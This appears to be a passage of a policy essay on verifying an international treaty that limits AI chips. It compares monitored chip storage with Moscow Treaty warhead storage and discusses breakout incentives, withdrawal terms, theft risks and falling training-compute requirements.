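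Keeping chips in storage could also make each country quicker to abandon the agreement. Suppose both have 100,000 chips in storage and can reinstall 2,000 a day. One starts in secret, and the other finds out at a monthly inspection 30 days later. Even if the second country starts immediately, it will be 60,000 chips behind and will finish 30 days later. Each therefore has a reason to move first if it expects the agreement to fail. A seal that reports within a day would cut the lead to 2,000 chips, so it would remove most of the advantage of cheating first as well as give warning.

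The critic of *AI 2040* raises a related problem. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments may disagree about whether a particular AI project is dangerous, and a government could use that uncertainty as an excuse to leave the agreement. Monitored storage has an advantage here over rules that depend on judging what a model can do, because it is much easier to tell that a store has been opened than that a training run is dangerous.

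The Moscow Treaty let either country withdraw on three months' notice. In 90 days, a country reinstalling 2,000 chips a day could reinstall 180,000. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. A country could keep its chips only by staying in the agreement. This would remove much of the temptation to leave, but only if the other countries could enforce the rule against a government that had already decided to break its word.

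They also describe stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or countries could keep important equipment in a third country, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. Storage in a third country would especially suit surplus chips, because their owners would not need to use them and a departing government would have to get them back before reinstalling any.

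Stored chips would also attract thieves. Senators in 2002 worried about theft from Russian warhead bunkers, but a stolen warhead would have been hard to sell or use, while a stolen AI chip would have plenty of ordinary buyers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container that looks like ordinary commercial equipment from the outside. A thief could split a large haul into groups below the 16-chip threshold, and the draft does not require inspection of groups that small.

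The risk of theft is a reason to store chips in fewer places and guard them better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends treating AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials and keeping them in fewer places so they are easier to monitor. The notes to Article V in an earlier version of MIRI's draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, add that concentrating chips would make them easier to destroy if a country persisted in breaking the treaty. That would give the other side more leverage, but it would also give a country that distrusted its partners a reason to scatter its chips or hide some of them.

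### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Powell could defend a treaty without verification because a few hundred hidden Russian warheads would not have changed the strategic balance. Hidden chips would worry a government that fears losing an AI race, because a rival with more chips can train more powerful models. A government that fears superintelligence itself could tolerate even less cheating, since it would regard one secret project as a threat no matter how many chips it had in its own storage.

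A violation would also be harder to undo. If Russia had put warheads back on its missiles, it could have taken them off again after a protest. A country that reinstalled its chips and trained a banned model could return every chip to the warehouse and still keep, copy or publish the model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem with models that developers have already released, and they think nobody can now stop people from using them. An inspector who arrived after the chips were returned might find nothing wrong, which is another reason to prefer a seal that records every opening to an occasional count.

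Stored chips could become more dangerous over time because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years in storage, 100,000 chips could train a model that would have required 2.7 million of the same chips, running for the same time, when they were first stored. A fixed limit on the number of chips would therefore weaken every year unless the parties lowered it. The draft tries to slow this by restricting research on better training methods, which would be much harder to monitor than a warehouse. The Moscow Treaty's negotiators did not face this problem, because warheads do not become more powerful in storage.
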